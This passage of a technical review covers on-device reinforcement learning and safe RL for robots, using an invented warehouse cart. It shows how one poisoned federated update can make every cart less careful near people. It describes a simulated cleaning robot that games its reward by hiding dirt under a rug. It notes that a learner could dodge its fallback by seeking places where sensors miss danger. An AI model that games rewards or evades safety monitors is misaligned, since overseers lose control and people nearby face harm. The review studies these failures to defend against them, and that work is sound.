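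| Energy the device spends | On training | On radio and waiting | On occasional radio use | On training and radio |
| If the connection fails | Learning continues | Learning stops, the old policy runs on | Learning stops, the old policy runs on | The device learns alone or misses the round |
| Who can inspect an update | Usually nobody in time | Engineers on site | The developer, before release | The developer, unless encryption hides individual updates |

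*Towards Personalized, Precise and Survey-Free Environment Recognition* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Huawei in which a policy on the phone decides when to switch from WiFi to the mobile network. The phone compares its current signals with patterns stored from the user's earlier walks, and sends summaries and user feedback to the cloud. The cloud trains the policy with PPO and periodically sends a compact version back. In an office, the average time to switch fell from 13.7 to 6.7 seconds over five days. The gain was smaller at a building's exit, and on one day out of ten the phone switched more slowly than before.

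The comparison was with a fixed signal-strength rule, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning rather than the pattern matching. To protect privacy, the phone replaces network identifiers with hashes (scrambled codes), but anyone with a list of known WiFi access points could hash the list and look for matches.

### Local and remote training on the same devices

Nieto, de la Iglesia and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Task Offloading*, measured both options on a Raspberry Pi 4, a Jetson Nano and the much more powerful Jetson AGX Orin. Each device received a stream of computing tasks, and an agent chose whether to run each one on the device, send it to a nearby server over a private 5G network, or send it to a cloud server. The agent observed five numbers: the free capacity of the device and of the nearby server,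 the network speed, and the size and deadline of the task. Its reward was minus the energy used if the task met its deadline, and a fixed penalty if it didn't.

After every task, the agents learned from only the newest step, without a large replay buffer. One was an actor-critic agent and the other used Q-learning with a neural network. In the remote version, the device sent each step to the nearby server, which made one update and returned the new weights.

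For Q-learning, a remote update took between 0.25 and 0.35 seconds, and local updates were much faster on all three devices. Local training also used less energy, because a device still draws power while it waits for an answer. When Nieto and colleagues added traffic from 50 simulated devices and kept the server's processor 80 to 100% busy, remote training slowed further. Remote training kept pace with local training only for the actor-critic agent on the Raspberry Pi over a quiet network. That agent still failed to find the best actions, which they attribute to the board's limited computing power.

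This is good evidence for training small networks locally, but the remote version was about as inefficient as it could be. Judging by its layer sizes, the Q-learning network has about 200,000 parameters, or 0.8 MB at 4 bytes each, and the server returned all of them after every task. A server that collected an hour of experience and then sent one update would use the radio far less. The server also had an old processor and no graphics chip, though graphics chips didn't help on the Jetsons, because an update from a single step involves too little parallel work.

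### A memory budget

A learner with a replay buffer needs much more memory. CogRun, a published reinforcement-learning system, uses 36 inputs, 3 actions and hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Each connection between neighbouring layers has a weight, and each unit after the input has one further parameter, its bias:

actor = 36 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 3 + 899 biases = 183,555

If the critic receives both the observation and the action, it has 39 inputs, one output and 184,833 parameters. The two networks then have about 368,000 parameters in total.

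Training stores five numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient, the Adam optimiser's two running averages, and an older copy of the value for computing stable targets. Each entry in the replay buffer holds 76 numbers: 36 for each of its two observations, 3 for the action and 1 for the reward.

| Item | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic during training | 368,388 × 5 × 4 bytes | 7.4 MB |
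| Replay buffer of one million steps | (36 + 3 + 1 + 36) × 4 bytes × 1,000,000 | 304 MB |
| Actor alone, one byte per parameter | 183,555 × 1 byte | 184 KB |

At 20 steps a second, the buffer takes about 14 hours to fill. Training also needs space for intermediate results, roughly 1.8 MB if each update uses 256 steps.

*Consolidating TinyML Lifecycle with Large Language Models* (Wu, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025) gives the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense as a typical small board, with a 64 MHz clock, 256 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage. This board might run the policy, but it couldn't train it this way. The one-byte actor would fit into working memory and leave about 72 KB free. The networks in training would need 29 times the board's working memory, and the buffer almost 1,200 times. The free 72 KB would hold only 12 seconds of experience, even if it were used for nothing else.

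A million steps of the cart's experience would take up less than a tenth of the memory on a 4 GB Raspberry Pi if each observation is 36 numbers. If the cart instead stored two 64 by 64 pixel colour images per step, a million steps would take up almost 25 GB.

Large models exceed the memory limits of even much bigger devices. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large models on robots and similar machines, puts the memory needed to run OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, at about 14 GB. That is close to or above what a Jetson Orin NX has available. Training all of OpenVLA's parameters would take 140 GB if each required storing five 4-byte numbers.

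### Running a policy with whole numbers

The figure of 184 KB depends on quantisation, which stores each parameter as a small whole number to be multiplied by a shared scale factor. A whole number stored in one byte lies between −128 and 127. Quantisation also saves time on chips that lack hardware for floating-point numbers (numbers with a movable decimal point) and have to process them in software.

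In *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints*, Liu, Viswanadha and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a walking policy for a four-legged robot less than a centimetre in size. They trained it on 4,096 simulated robots making 120 decisions a second, then ran it on a 2 by 3 millimetre chip with a 5 MHz processor. The chip runs the policy, which has only 11,976 parameters, but doesn't train it.

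| Version of the policy | Decisions per second | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point, at the training rate | 120 | 1.3 mm/s |
| Floating point, on the chip | 5 at most | not reported |
| One byte, one scale per output unit | 48 | 4.5 mm/s |
| One byte, one scale per layer | 53 | 4.8 mm/s |

The errors of the quantised versions are tolerable at the commanded speeds of 50 to 100 millimetres a second. These errors come from both rounding and deciding less often, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

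Making fewer decisions per second affected fast movement most. At 48 decisions a second, the robot's slow trot kept more of the reward it earned in training than its gallop did. Liu and colleagues estimate that the gallop needs about 85 decisions a second, which would require a clock speed of nearly 9 MHz. They propose choosing the gait according to the power available. By the same reasoning, the cart should have a lower top speed when its computer slows down.

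Nobody had built the microrobot, so the chip controlled a simulated one, and the simulation paused whenever the chip was calculating. A real robot would keep moving during the 21-millisecond calculation. The team also put the quantised policy on a larger robot, which walked over uneven ground at 60 decisions a second, but they reported no measurements from that test.

The chip took about 9 clock cycles per multiplication in the network. At that rate, the Arduino's 64 MHz processor would take about 25 milliseconds to run CogRun's actor once, half the time available at 20 decisions a second. Updating both networks on 256 steps would take about 39 seconds, even if the Arduino had enough memory. Its processor is a more capable type than the chip's, so the real times would be shorter, but still too long for such training to be practical.

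Rounding can also change which action a policy chooses. Suppose the cart's network estimates a value of 8.9 for driving slowly and 8.7 for driving fast. To improve safety, the designers have set a large penalty, 100, for hitting a person. The one-byte scale therefore has to reach from −100 to 100, which makes each step 0.79, too coarse to separate the two values. Both round to 11 steps, so the actions look equal, and if the software breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list, the cart may drive fast.

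A separate quantisation scale for each output doesn't help if both outputs need the same wide range. Engineers can compare the actions of the original and quantised policies on recorded observations, particularly where two actions have similar values. They should also run the safety tests on the quantised version, because that version will operate around people in the aisle.

### Making the training smaller

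Training with whole numbers is harder than running a policy with them, because learning depends on small corrections. The cart's first Q-learning update raised a value from 4 to 4.24. A table that stored only whole numbers would round this back to 4, so the cart would learn nothing no matter how many times it repeated the trip.

*Tin-Tin* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rescaling. Its software stores weights and errors as one-byte numbers and tracks their scale separately. Before each update, it scales the gradients so that the largest change is a fixed fraction of the weights' range, such as a sixteenth. Changes too small for this scale disappear. The convergence proof for Q-learning also requires steps that shrink, but these steps don't shrink as learning settles unless the designers reduce the fraction.

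On a chip without floating-point hardware, multiplying two 8-by-8 matrices took 148 microseconds with one-byte numbers and 3,551 with floating point. The one-byte version used about a thirtieth of the energy. For complete training runs, Hu and colleagues report savings of up to 82% in energy and 40% in memory. On a chip with floating-point hardware, their method still saved memory but was slower.

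Researchers trained networks to reproduce the normal vibrations of a motor, so that a large error would signal a fault. The whole-number version had an error of 0.0050 on healthy motors and 0.0107 on faulty ones. The better floating-point version had errors of 0.0073 and 0.0065, so it missed the faults. Floating point is the more precise format, so its poor result probably comes from a badly chosen learning rate. The experiment did not test reinforcement learning, where the targets keep changing and small errors could matter more.

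The replay buffer is easier to shrink. Each step's next observation is also the following step's first observation, so storing it only once reduces CogRun's buffer from 304 MB to about 160 MB. Storing one byte per number brings it to 40 MB, and keeping only the latest 10,000 steps brings it to 0.4 MB. Even 0.4 MB is too much for the Arduino, and 10,000 steps cover just over eight minutes, so new steps would overwrite a near miss before the end of the hour. Designers could reserve part of the buffer for near misses, but the cart would then train on them much more often than they occur.

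Another way to fit learning onto the device is to freeze most of the network, as RL Token does with its large model. Training only the last layers of CogRun's actor and critic would mean updating 516 parameters, using about 10 KB of memory, and the frozen layers could stay in flash storage. The device could then reweight the features those layers detect but couldn't learn to detect new ones. If the frozen layers don't detect the shine of a polished floor, no change to the last layers will make the cart slow down in response to it.

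Neural-Fly, a drone controller that O'Connell and colleagues published in 2022, goes further in this direction. A network trained in advance turns the drone's motion into a few signals φ₁, φ₂ and so on. In flight, the controller adjusts only the coefficients of a sum:

estimated wind force = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

The method fits the coefficients to the forces on the drone without using a reward, so it is adaptive control, not reinforcement learning. Updating so few coefficients takes little computation, and engineers can limit each one. The method can't compensate for forces that the learned signals don't describe.

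A device can also learn without gradients. Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch (2026), in *tinyDSM*, built a 150-gram wheeled robot around an RP2040 microcontroller, which has 264 KB of memory. Their software uses about 9 KB of it. For each skill, such as driving straight or turning by a set angle, the robot tries motor settings and receives a score. For driving a set distance, the score is

score = 1 − |distance driven − target distance| / (half the target distance)

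The robot counts a skill as learned when its score reaches 0.95, which for a 50-millimetre drive means stopping within 1.25 millimetres of the target. It improves its settings by simulated annealing. It makes a random change and keeps it if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a worse result to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as learning proceeds.

The robot learned its basic movements in about 4.5 minutes. A 380-gram load, more than twice the robot's own weight, lowered its scores, and it relearned the affected skills in about 9 minutes. That is impressive for a toy-sized robot, but a cart that misjudged its stopping distance for 9 minutes after being loaded would be dangerous.

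The method works because each skill has only one or two settings to find. Random changes to the 183,555 parameters of CogRun's actor would very rarely help. The robot does not correct a learned movement while executing it, and a camera connected to a desktop computer measured the robot's position. In a simulation of the same skills, Q-learning was slightly faster than simulated annealing.

*On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (Ellis, 2026) shows that a cheap chip can train a small image classifier from start to finish. Training the 20,595-parameter network on 90 images took about 9 minutes and used 0.07 watt-hours. Training needed about 750 KB of memory, while running the trained network needed 235 KB. In the example run, the classifier labelled seven of nine test images correctly, but nine images are too few to judge its accuracy.

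| System | Hardware | What the device does | Is it reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nieto and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4, two Jetsons | Updates an agent after every task | Yes, on the device |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 MHz microrobot chip | Runs a fixed policy | Yes, but only in simulation beforehand |
| Kobelrausch and colleagues | RP2040 microcontroller | Searches for motor settings by trial and score | In a broad sense, with Q-learning only in simulation |
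| Hu and colleagues | Two microcontroller boards | Trains fault and signal detectors | No |
| Ellis | ESP32-S3 microcontroller with 8 MB of extra memory | Trains an image classifier | No |

Reinforcement learning with neural networks is therefore feasible on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi, at least for small problems. On microcontrollers, the evidence covers running policies, training small networks on fixed data, and adjusting a few numbers by trial and error.

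### Late commands and stale policies

A processor that is busy training may send a command too late. A cart that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each. If a training update occupies the processor for 200 milliseconds, the cart misses four decisions and, at 2 metres per second, travels 40 centimetres on an old command.

Ellis encountered a harmless version of this problem. A user who wanted to stop the training might have had to wait up to 15 seconds for the current batch to finish, so the program now checks the touch sensor after every third image. A cart needs a stop button that doesn't depend on the training program.

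Giving control its own processor core solves only part of the problem. Grover and colleagues group the difficulties of running large models on such devices under eight headings, including memory shared by the model and the sensors, heat, and unpredictable scheduling. When a model moves its weights through shared memory, it can delay sensor data even if control has its own core. Sustained work heats the chip until it slows down, so a two-minute timing test can miss a delay that appears after an hour. Training adds to all of these loads. Engineers should measure the longest delay, not the average, with training running and the device hot. A simpler solution for the cart is to train only while it is at its charger.

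Moving the training off the device avoids most of this, but the device may then run a stale policy. If the cloud retrains the policy once a week and cleaners polish the floor on Monday, the cart may drive for days as if the floor still had its old grip. An update can also be stale when it arrives, if it was trained on experience from before the change. A cart that was offline when the developer withdrew a faulty policy will keep using it. One precaution is to give each policy an expiry date, after which the cart drives slowly until it can connect.

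Partial updates can also combine layers that have never been tested together. Suppose each cart has adjusted its last layer to suit its own wheels, and the developer then replaces the layers underneath. The adjustments were fitted to the old layers' outputs, and the new layers produce different ones. The developer tested the new layers without the adjustments, and the cart tested its adjustments only with the old layers. The cart should either reset its adjustments when the new version arrives or send them to the developer for testing before it installs the update.

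### Poisoned updates in federated learning

Federated learning can save a lot of data traffic. With CogRun's configuration, an hour of experience takes up 22 MB, while one set of changes to both networks takes up 1.5 MB. But the server has to trust updates from devices it can't monitor.

Poisoning means sending updates that make the shared policy worse. If updates are simply averaged, one device is enough to do this. Suppose ten carts share a policy, and one of its parameters controls how strongly a cart slows down near people. Nine carts have learned to slow down more, and each sends a change of +0.2. An attacker controls the tenth and sends −5. The average change is −0.32, so all ten carts would slow down less near people.

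| How the server combines the ten changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | (9 × 0.2 − 5) / 10 = −0.32 |
| Average, with each change limited to ±0.5 | (9 × 0.2 − 0.5) / 10 = +0.13 |
| Median | +0.2 |

With plain averaging, all ten carts become less careful. The limit keeps the change in the right direction but lets the attacker weaken it every round. Taking the median removes the attacker's influence, as long as most of the carts are honest. In 2021, Fan and colleagues published a federated reinforcement-learning method whose convergence guarantee also requires that fewer than half of the devices be faulty or hostile.

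These defences also suppress unusual but correct updates. If the tenth cart works on the only slippery floor and sends +2 because it has nearly hit someone, taking the median discards that update too. The server can't tell from the numbers alone whether an unusual update is false or reflects something the other carts haven't learned.

Reinforcement learning makes poisoned updates harder to correct, because the shared policy determines what experience the devices collect next. If a poisoned update makes all the carts avoid one aisle, none of them will gather the experience that would correct it. An attacker can also target one rare situation, such as a person in a particular colour of jacket, so that average performance stays normal.

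Inspecting each device's updates can conflict with privacy. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, which protects each site's data but prevents the server from taking a median or finding the device that sent −5. The server can still test the combined policy in simulation before sending it out, including in situations where people step in front of the cart.

An update can also do harm when nobody intends it. A cart whose contact sensor misses three out of four contacts will send an update that favors driving fast, because that appears to earn more reward. If all ten carts have this faulty sensor, their updates will be skewed in the same way, and neither limiting the updates nor taking their median will remove the error.

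## Limiting what the agent may do while it learns

A cart that updates its own policy can start driving differently during a shift, before anyone has tested the change. Its designers can limit the harm by capping the average rate of unsafe events, or by checking each action before the motors carry it out.

### A cap on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process caps the average. It adds a cost to the decision problem, separate from the reward, and asks for

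the policy π that maximises J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost (for the cart, 1 per contact) and d is the limit the designers choose.

With a separate limit, designers don't have to guess the weight of a penalty, which can be hard. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot spent far too long outside the safe zone when the penalty weight was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

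In the invented figures from earlier, the cart makes 12 deliveries and 2 contacts an hour when it drives fast, and 9 deliveries and no contacts when it drives slowly. Suppose the designers allow 0.5 contacts an hour and the sensor reports every contact. If the cart drives fast for a fraction p of the time, it makes 2p contacts and 9 + 3p deliveries an hour. To stay within the limit, p can be at most 0.25, so the cart can make at most 9.75 deliveries an hour.

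This best policy mixes the two speeds, although without the limit it would be best to use only one of them. In 1989, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proved that, for limits on long-run averages in a finite problem, the best policy never has to randomise in more states than there are limits. With a single limit, switching between speeds on a fixed schedule works as well as randomising, so the cart could drive fast for one hour in every four.

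### Learning the price of a contact

The usual way to train under such a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ (lambda), the multiplier:

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. With a penalty of λ per contact, driving fast is worth 12 − 2λ an hour and driving slowly is worth 9. The two are equal at λ = 1.5, the multiplier for the best mix of the two speeds. The cart drives fast when λ is lower than this and slowly when it is higher.

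Training has to find this price. After each round, the software compares the measured cost with the limit:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (measured cost − d))

Suppose the step is 0.4, λ starts at 0, and the cart finds the best policy for the current price in every round. It drives fast for three rounds while the price climbs to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. At 1.8 it switches to slow driving, and the price falls to 1.6 and then 1.4. Fast driving is now the best policy again. One fast round raises the price to 2.0, three slow rounds bring it back to 1.4, and these four rounds repeat forever. Over each cycle the cart averages exactly 0.5 contacts an hour, but in the fast round it makes 2 an hour.

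Real training runs oscillate in a similar way. In an experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated robot stayed roughly within its limit for about 350 updates, until it learned to run and its costs jumped faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in their simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that two Lagrangian methods for steering vehicles had oscillating costs during training, and that their policies behaved unstably in vehicle-in-the-loop tests. That comparison used a single random seed and favoured the method the paper proposed.

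Several methods make the multiplier respond sooner. The plain update reacts only to accumulated error, so in 2020 Stooke and colleagues added terms for the current error and its rate of change, as ordinary controllers do. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but was tested only in simulation.

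Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, has no lagging multiplier, because it calculates a new one from scratch at every update. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update. They proved that the new policy's cost then satisfies

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ (delta) is the limit on the policy's movement and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 × ε. If a single step can cost at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε is above about 0.07. The working version of CPO also replaces the exact problem with an approximation, and needs a recovery step for the times when an update breaks the limit anyway.

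*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared these methods in 18 simulated environments where robots have to avoid hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The table gives results relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores the safety constraints.

| | Return | Excess cost of the final policy | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
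| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO, the method with the theorem, broke its limits far more than the simpler Lagrangian method. This surprised Ray and colleagues, who included CPO's lead developer. The Lagrangian policies lost three quarters of the return by keeping to the limit. While learning, they still caused a quarter as many unsafe events as unrestricted training, and on a warehouse floor each of those would be a real contact.

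### What an average limit lets through

A cart can meet its limit and still make four contacts in an eight-hour shift. Bumping a person counts the same as bumping a shelf unless the designers weight them differently.

Ray and colleagues list stricter limits, including limits on the probability of a high total cost, on the average cost of the worst outcomes, and on the expected cost in every state. Suppose the designers accept at most a 1% chance of any contact in a shift. If contacts happen independently, the expected number per shift has to stay below about 0.01, so at 2 contacts an hour the cart may drive fast for only 18 seconds per shift. This kind of limit seems much closer to what designers want for contact with people, and in practice it means driving slowly.

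A constraint can be misspecified, just as a reward can. If the contact sensor registers only one contact in four, the cart can drive fast all the time and make 2 contacts an hour while the sensor registers 0.5. The cart then appears to meet the limit of 0.5 exactly, so the multiplier can fall to zero, even though the cart makes four times as many contacts as the designers allowed. They could lower the limit to 0.125 registered contacts an hour, but that correction is as fragile as raising the penalty was.

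Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward, and that a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot's task is. That is a good reason to keep the cost separate from the reward, but it doesn't help with the sensor, because a cost function reused for a new task still misses whatever the sensor can't detect.

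### A constraint aimed at a known fault

When designers know how an agent exploits its reward, they can try penalising that behaviour. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this in October 2026 with a simulated cleaning robot on a 25-cell grid, with dirt in four cells and a bin in one. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward counts cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

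A Q-learning agent trained on the proxy alone covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted a fixed penalty of 2 from the training reward for each use of the rug, and another 2 if the agent was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Hiding dirt now changed the training reward by 1 − 2 = −1.

| Final policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
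| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times it hid dirt | 2 | 0 |

The penalty worked on the behaviour it targeted, but demonstrations may have mattered as much. Osei recorded 20 episodes of honest cleaning and used them for half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent returned towards its old results even though the penalty was still in place. Osei trained and tested on one fixed layout, so it isn't clear whether the repaired policy would work in another room.

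Osei also proved that in this world

proxy total = true total + cost total

since every unit of dirt that disappears from view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot. If software stopped the episode once the cost reached a hard cap K, the true total would be at least the proxy total minus K, with certainty. The experiment used the fixed penalty and not the cap, so this stronger version remains untested.

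The same equation shows a discrepancy in the results. For the agent trained with the penalty, Osei gives a proxy total of 3, a true total of 2 and a cost of 1. This agent never hid dirt, so the cost must come from a unit it picked up and never delivered, yet the discussion describes the policy as free of abandonment. The discount may explain why the agent didn't deliver the unit. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, and a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps later is worth less than 1 at a discount of 0.95. The other agent's figures are also inconsistent. Twenty cells look clean at the start, so a final proxy reward of 23 implies a total of 3, but Osei gives 2.

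The equation holds because Osei built the world and could list every way to cheat in it. The cart's designers can penalise carrying the same box past the scanner twice once they have seen it happen, but the equation would fail as soon as the cart found a trick that isn't on their list.

### Checking every action

Limits on single actions don't wait for an average to build up. Three methods are common:

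| Method | What it does | Model it needs | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Blocks actions that could lead to breaking a written rule | A finite model of everything the environment may do | The written rule, against every event in the model |
| Control barrier function | Changes a command just enough to keep the machine in a safe set of states | Equations of motion | Staying in the safe set, if a suitable command always exists |
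| Fallback controller | Takes over when the machine reaches a limit | A physical model good enough for recovery | Recovery from the states in which it takes over |

Engineers write a shield's rule as a safety automaton, which *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines as a small machine that changes state with every observation and action. Breaking the rule moves the automaton out of its safe states, and it can't return to them.

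Suppose the rule is that the cart must never be in a junction with a person. In the finite model, the cart can drive fast (two cells per step), drive slowly (one cell) or wait, and a person may step into the junction at any moment. When the cart is two cells from the junction, the shield blocks fast driving, because a person could arrive during that step. It permits slow driving, because the cart can still wait at the next cell. When the cart is one cell away, the shield makes it wait until no one can enter the junction in the model, for instance because a gate has closed.

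*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, so engineers can check a cart's shield once and leave it in place while the cart keeps learning. In the published tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. But the guarantee depends on the finite model being right. If the model omits a doorway in the real aisle, the guarantee doesn't cover people who come through it.

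Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion. Designers choose a function h of the state x that is zero or positive wherever the machine is safe. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition that a command u has to meet as

∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here f describes how the state changes by itself, B describes the effect of the command, and α is a positive number. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The machine may approach the edge of the safe set, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not decrease. At each moment, a filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's command.

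For a cart that has to stay half a metre from any obstacle, h could be the distance minus 0.5. If the command sets the speed directly, the condition becomes

speed ≤ α × (distance − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, the cart may drive at 2 metres per second until it is 2.5 metres away, and it must have slowed to 0.5 metres per second by the time it is 1 metre away. With α = 4, it may keep its full speed until it is 1 metre away, but it then has to brake at 8 metres per second squared. If its tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.5, it can brake at only 4.9, so no available command meets the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* and give tests that rule it out for linear systems.

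A real motor command changes the cart's acceleration, and only later its distance from the obstacle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, explains that the command then drops out of the inequality, so the filter can't enforce it. Designers can solve this by including the stopping distance in h:

h = distance − 0.5 − v² / (2μg)

This makes the filter depend on the friction coefficient μ. At 2 metres per second and an assumed coefficient of 0.5, h reaches zero 0.91 metres from the obstacle. If the cart brakes fully from there and the real coefficient is 0.3, it takes 0.68 metres to stop and ends up 0.23 metres from the obstacle, less than half the intended distance.

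Researchers have extended the guarantee to disturbances, but in a weaker form. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) present a filter that keeps the system within the original limits as long as the disturbances stay within a known bound. They also offer a faster, learned approximation for computers with little time per decision, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. On a small edge device, designers may have to choose between speed and the formal guarantee.

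A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses systems that the filter causes to stop in the wrong place or circle endlessly. If a shelf stands directly between the cart and the dock, the cart may stop in front of it and stay there.

### Handing control to a fallback

A fallback controller takes over from the learned policy only when the machine gets close to a limit. In *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), the fallback controller must keep the machine within the safety limits, using only permitted commands, and return it to an inner region, where the learner regains control.

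The inner region has the same shape as the safe set but is smaller, which leaves a buffer between them. Mao and colleagues explain that a fallback usually can't bring a machine back from the outer limit without delay, because computing, communication and motors all take time. The fallback therefore takes over at the inner boundary. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which the fallback's physical model is also updated with the latest sensor readings at each handover.

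By the earlier figures, a cart at 2 metres per second needs 0.61 to 0.88 metres to react and stop, depending on the floor, so its buffer has to be at least that wide.

With any of these methods, the agent can learn the wrong thing if its experience is recorded incorrectly. If the policy chooses to drive fast, the filter slows the cart down, and the replay buffer records "fast, no contact", the agent learns that driving fast there is safe. The buffer has to record the action the cart actually carried out. Engineers also have to keep the filter or fallback in place after training, because the policy has not learned to act safely without it.

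### A shield that adapts to hidden conditions

The friction example shows how a check can fail when it relies on a fixed model. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, let the shield estimate the conditions as it works. Their shield predicts the next state with a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, much as Neural-Fly predicts wind forces, and fits the weights to recent motion. The policy receives the same weights as an extra input. At each step:

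1. If the robot is far from any hazard, the policy's action goes ahead unchecked.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions and the model predicts where each would lead.
3. The shield subtracts a margin for prediction error from each predicted safety distance.
4. It picks at random among the best actions whose result is still positive. If there are none, it takes the least unsafe one.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from the size of past errors. In its basic form, with 100 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 2%, the software takes the 99th smallest error as its bound for the next one. The adaptive version that Kwon and colleagues use also adjusts the bound as conditions change.

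Their theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ + ε × (1 − δ)

where δ is the accepted failure rate of the predictions and ε covers the remaining ways to fail, above all steps without a safe action to choose. It assumes that the error margins are well calibrated and that safety distances don't change abruptly with the state. If a safe action always exists, the bound is δ. For a cart that makes 20 decisions a second, a δ of 2% would still permit an unsafe step every 2.5 seconds on average. If ε is 0.1, the bound rises to nearly 12%, and since the theorem allows any ε up to 1, it promises little until someone has measured how often the robot runs out of safe actions.

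Kwon and colleagues tested simulated robots on four navigation and pushing tasks with varying gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. These parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The final tests used values outside that range, between 0.15 and 2.5, and more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training penalty for actions likely to lead to high costs, consistently gave one of the best trade-offs between reward and safety. The six rival methods did worse even though they received the true parameters. CPO kept its costs low but earned little reward, the reverse of its result in the 2019 comparison, so its behaviour seems to depend heavily on the task and the limit.

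The full check ran on 7 to 29% of steps, and the method as a whole increased the computing time per episode by 5 to 45%. Some individual steps were delayed more than the average suggests. In one pushing task, the check ran on only 7.5% of steps, but the episode took 1.55 seconds longer to compute. If an episode has 1,000 steps and all the extra time went into those checks, each check took about 20 milliseconds. A small onboard computer would probably need longer.

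The prediction functions needed a million steps of recorded experience before training began. All the tests were in simulation, with three training runs per method. Kwon and colleagues warn that such a shield can create false confidence if its recordings don't cover extreme conditions, and recommend it as one of several layers of protection.

### CogRun in the forest

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, August 2026) describes CogRun, a real four-legged robot that learns entirely on its own computer, a Jetson AGX Orin with 64 GB of memory. The robot needs neither a map nor a wireless connection.

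The learner, an actor-critic agent, runs on the graphics chip and acts 20 times a second. A fallback that does not learn runs on the main processor at 200 times a second, alongside the program that switches between the two. A cart moving at 2 metres per second would travel 10 centimetres between the learner's decisions, but only 1 centimetre between the fallback's. Because the learner and the fallback run on separate processors, a slow training step doesn't directly delay the fallback, though the processors still share memory.

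The software stores the learner's and the fallback's experience in separate replay buffers and trains on both. It picks the entries most similar to the present situation instead of drawing them at random, and gives extra weight to kinds of experience that are frequent or recent.

The learner's command blends the actor's choice with an average of the fallback's past actions in similar situations. That average gets more weight as the robot's state approaches its limits. The reward favours a stable body, distance from obstacles, progress towards the goal and speed, and the learner loses 0.5 for each step on which the fallback is active. Without this penalty, the learner could rely on the fallback to keep it safe. But the learner can also avoid the penalty by finding places where the fallback's sensors miss the danger, as the cart would if it avoided the ceiling camera.

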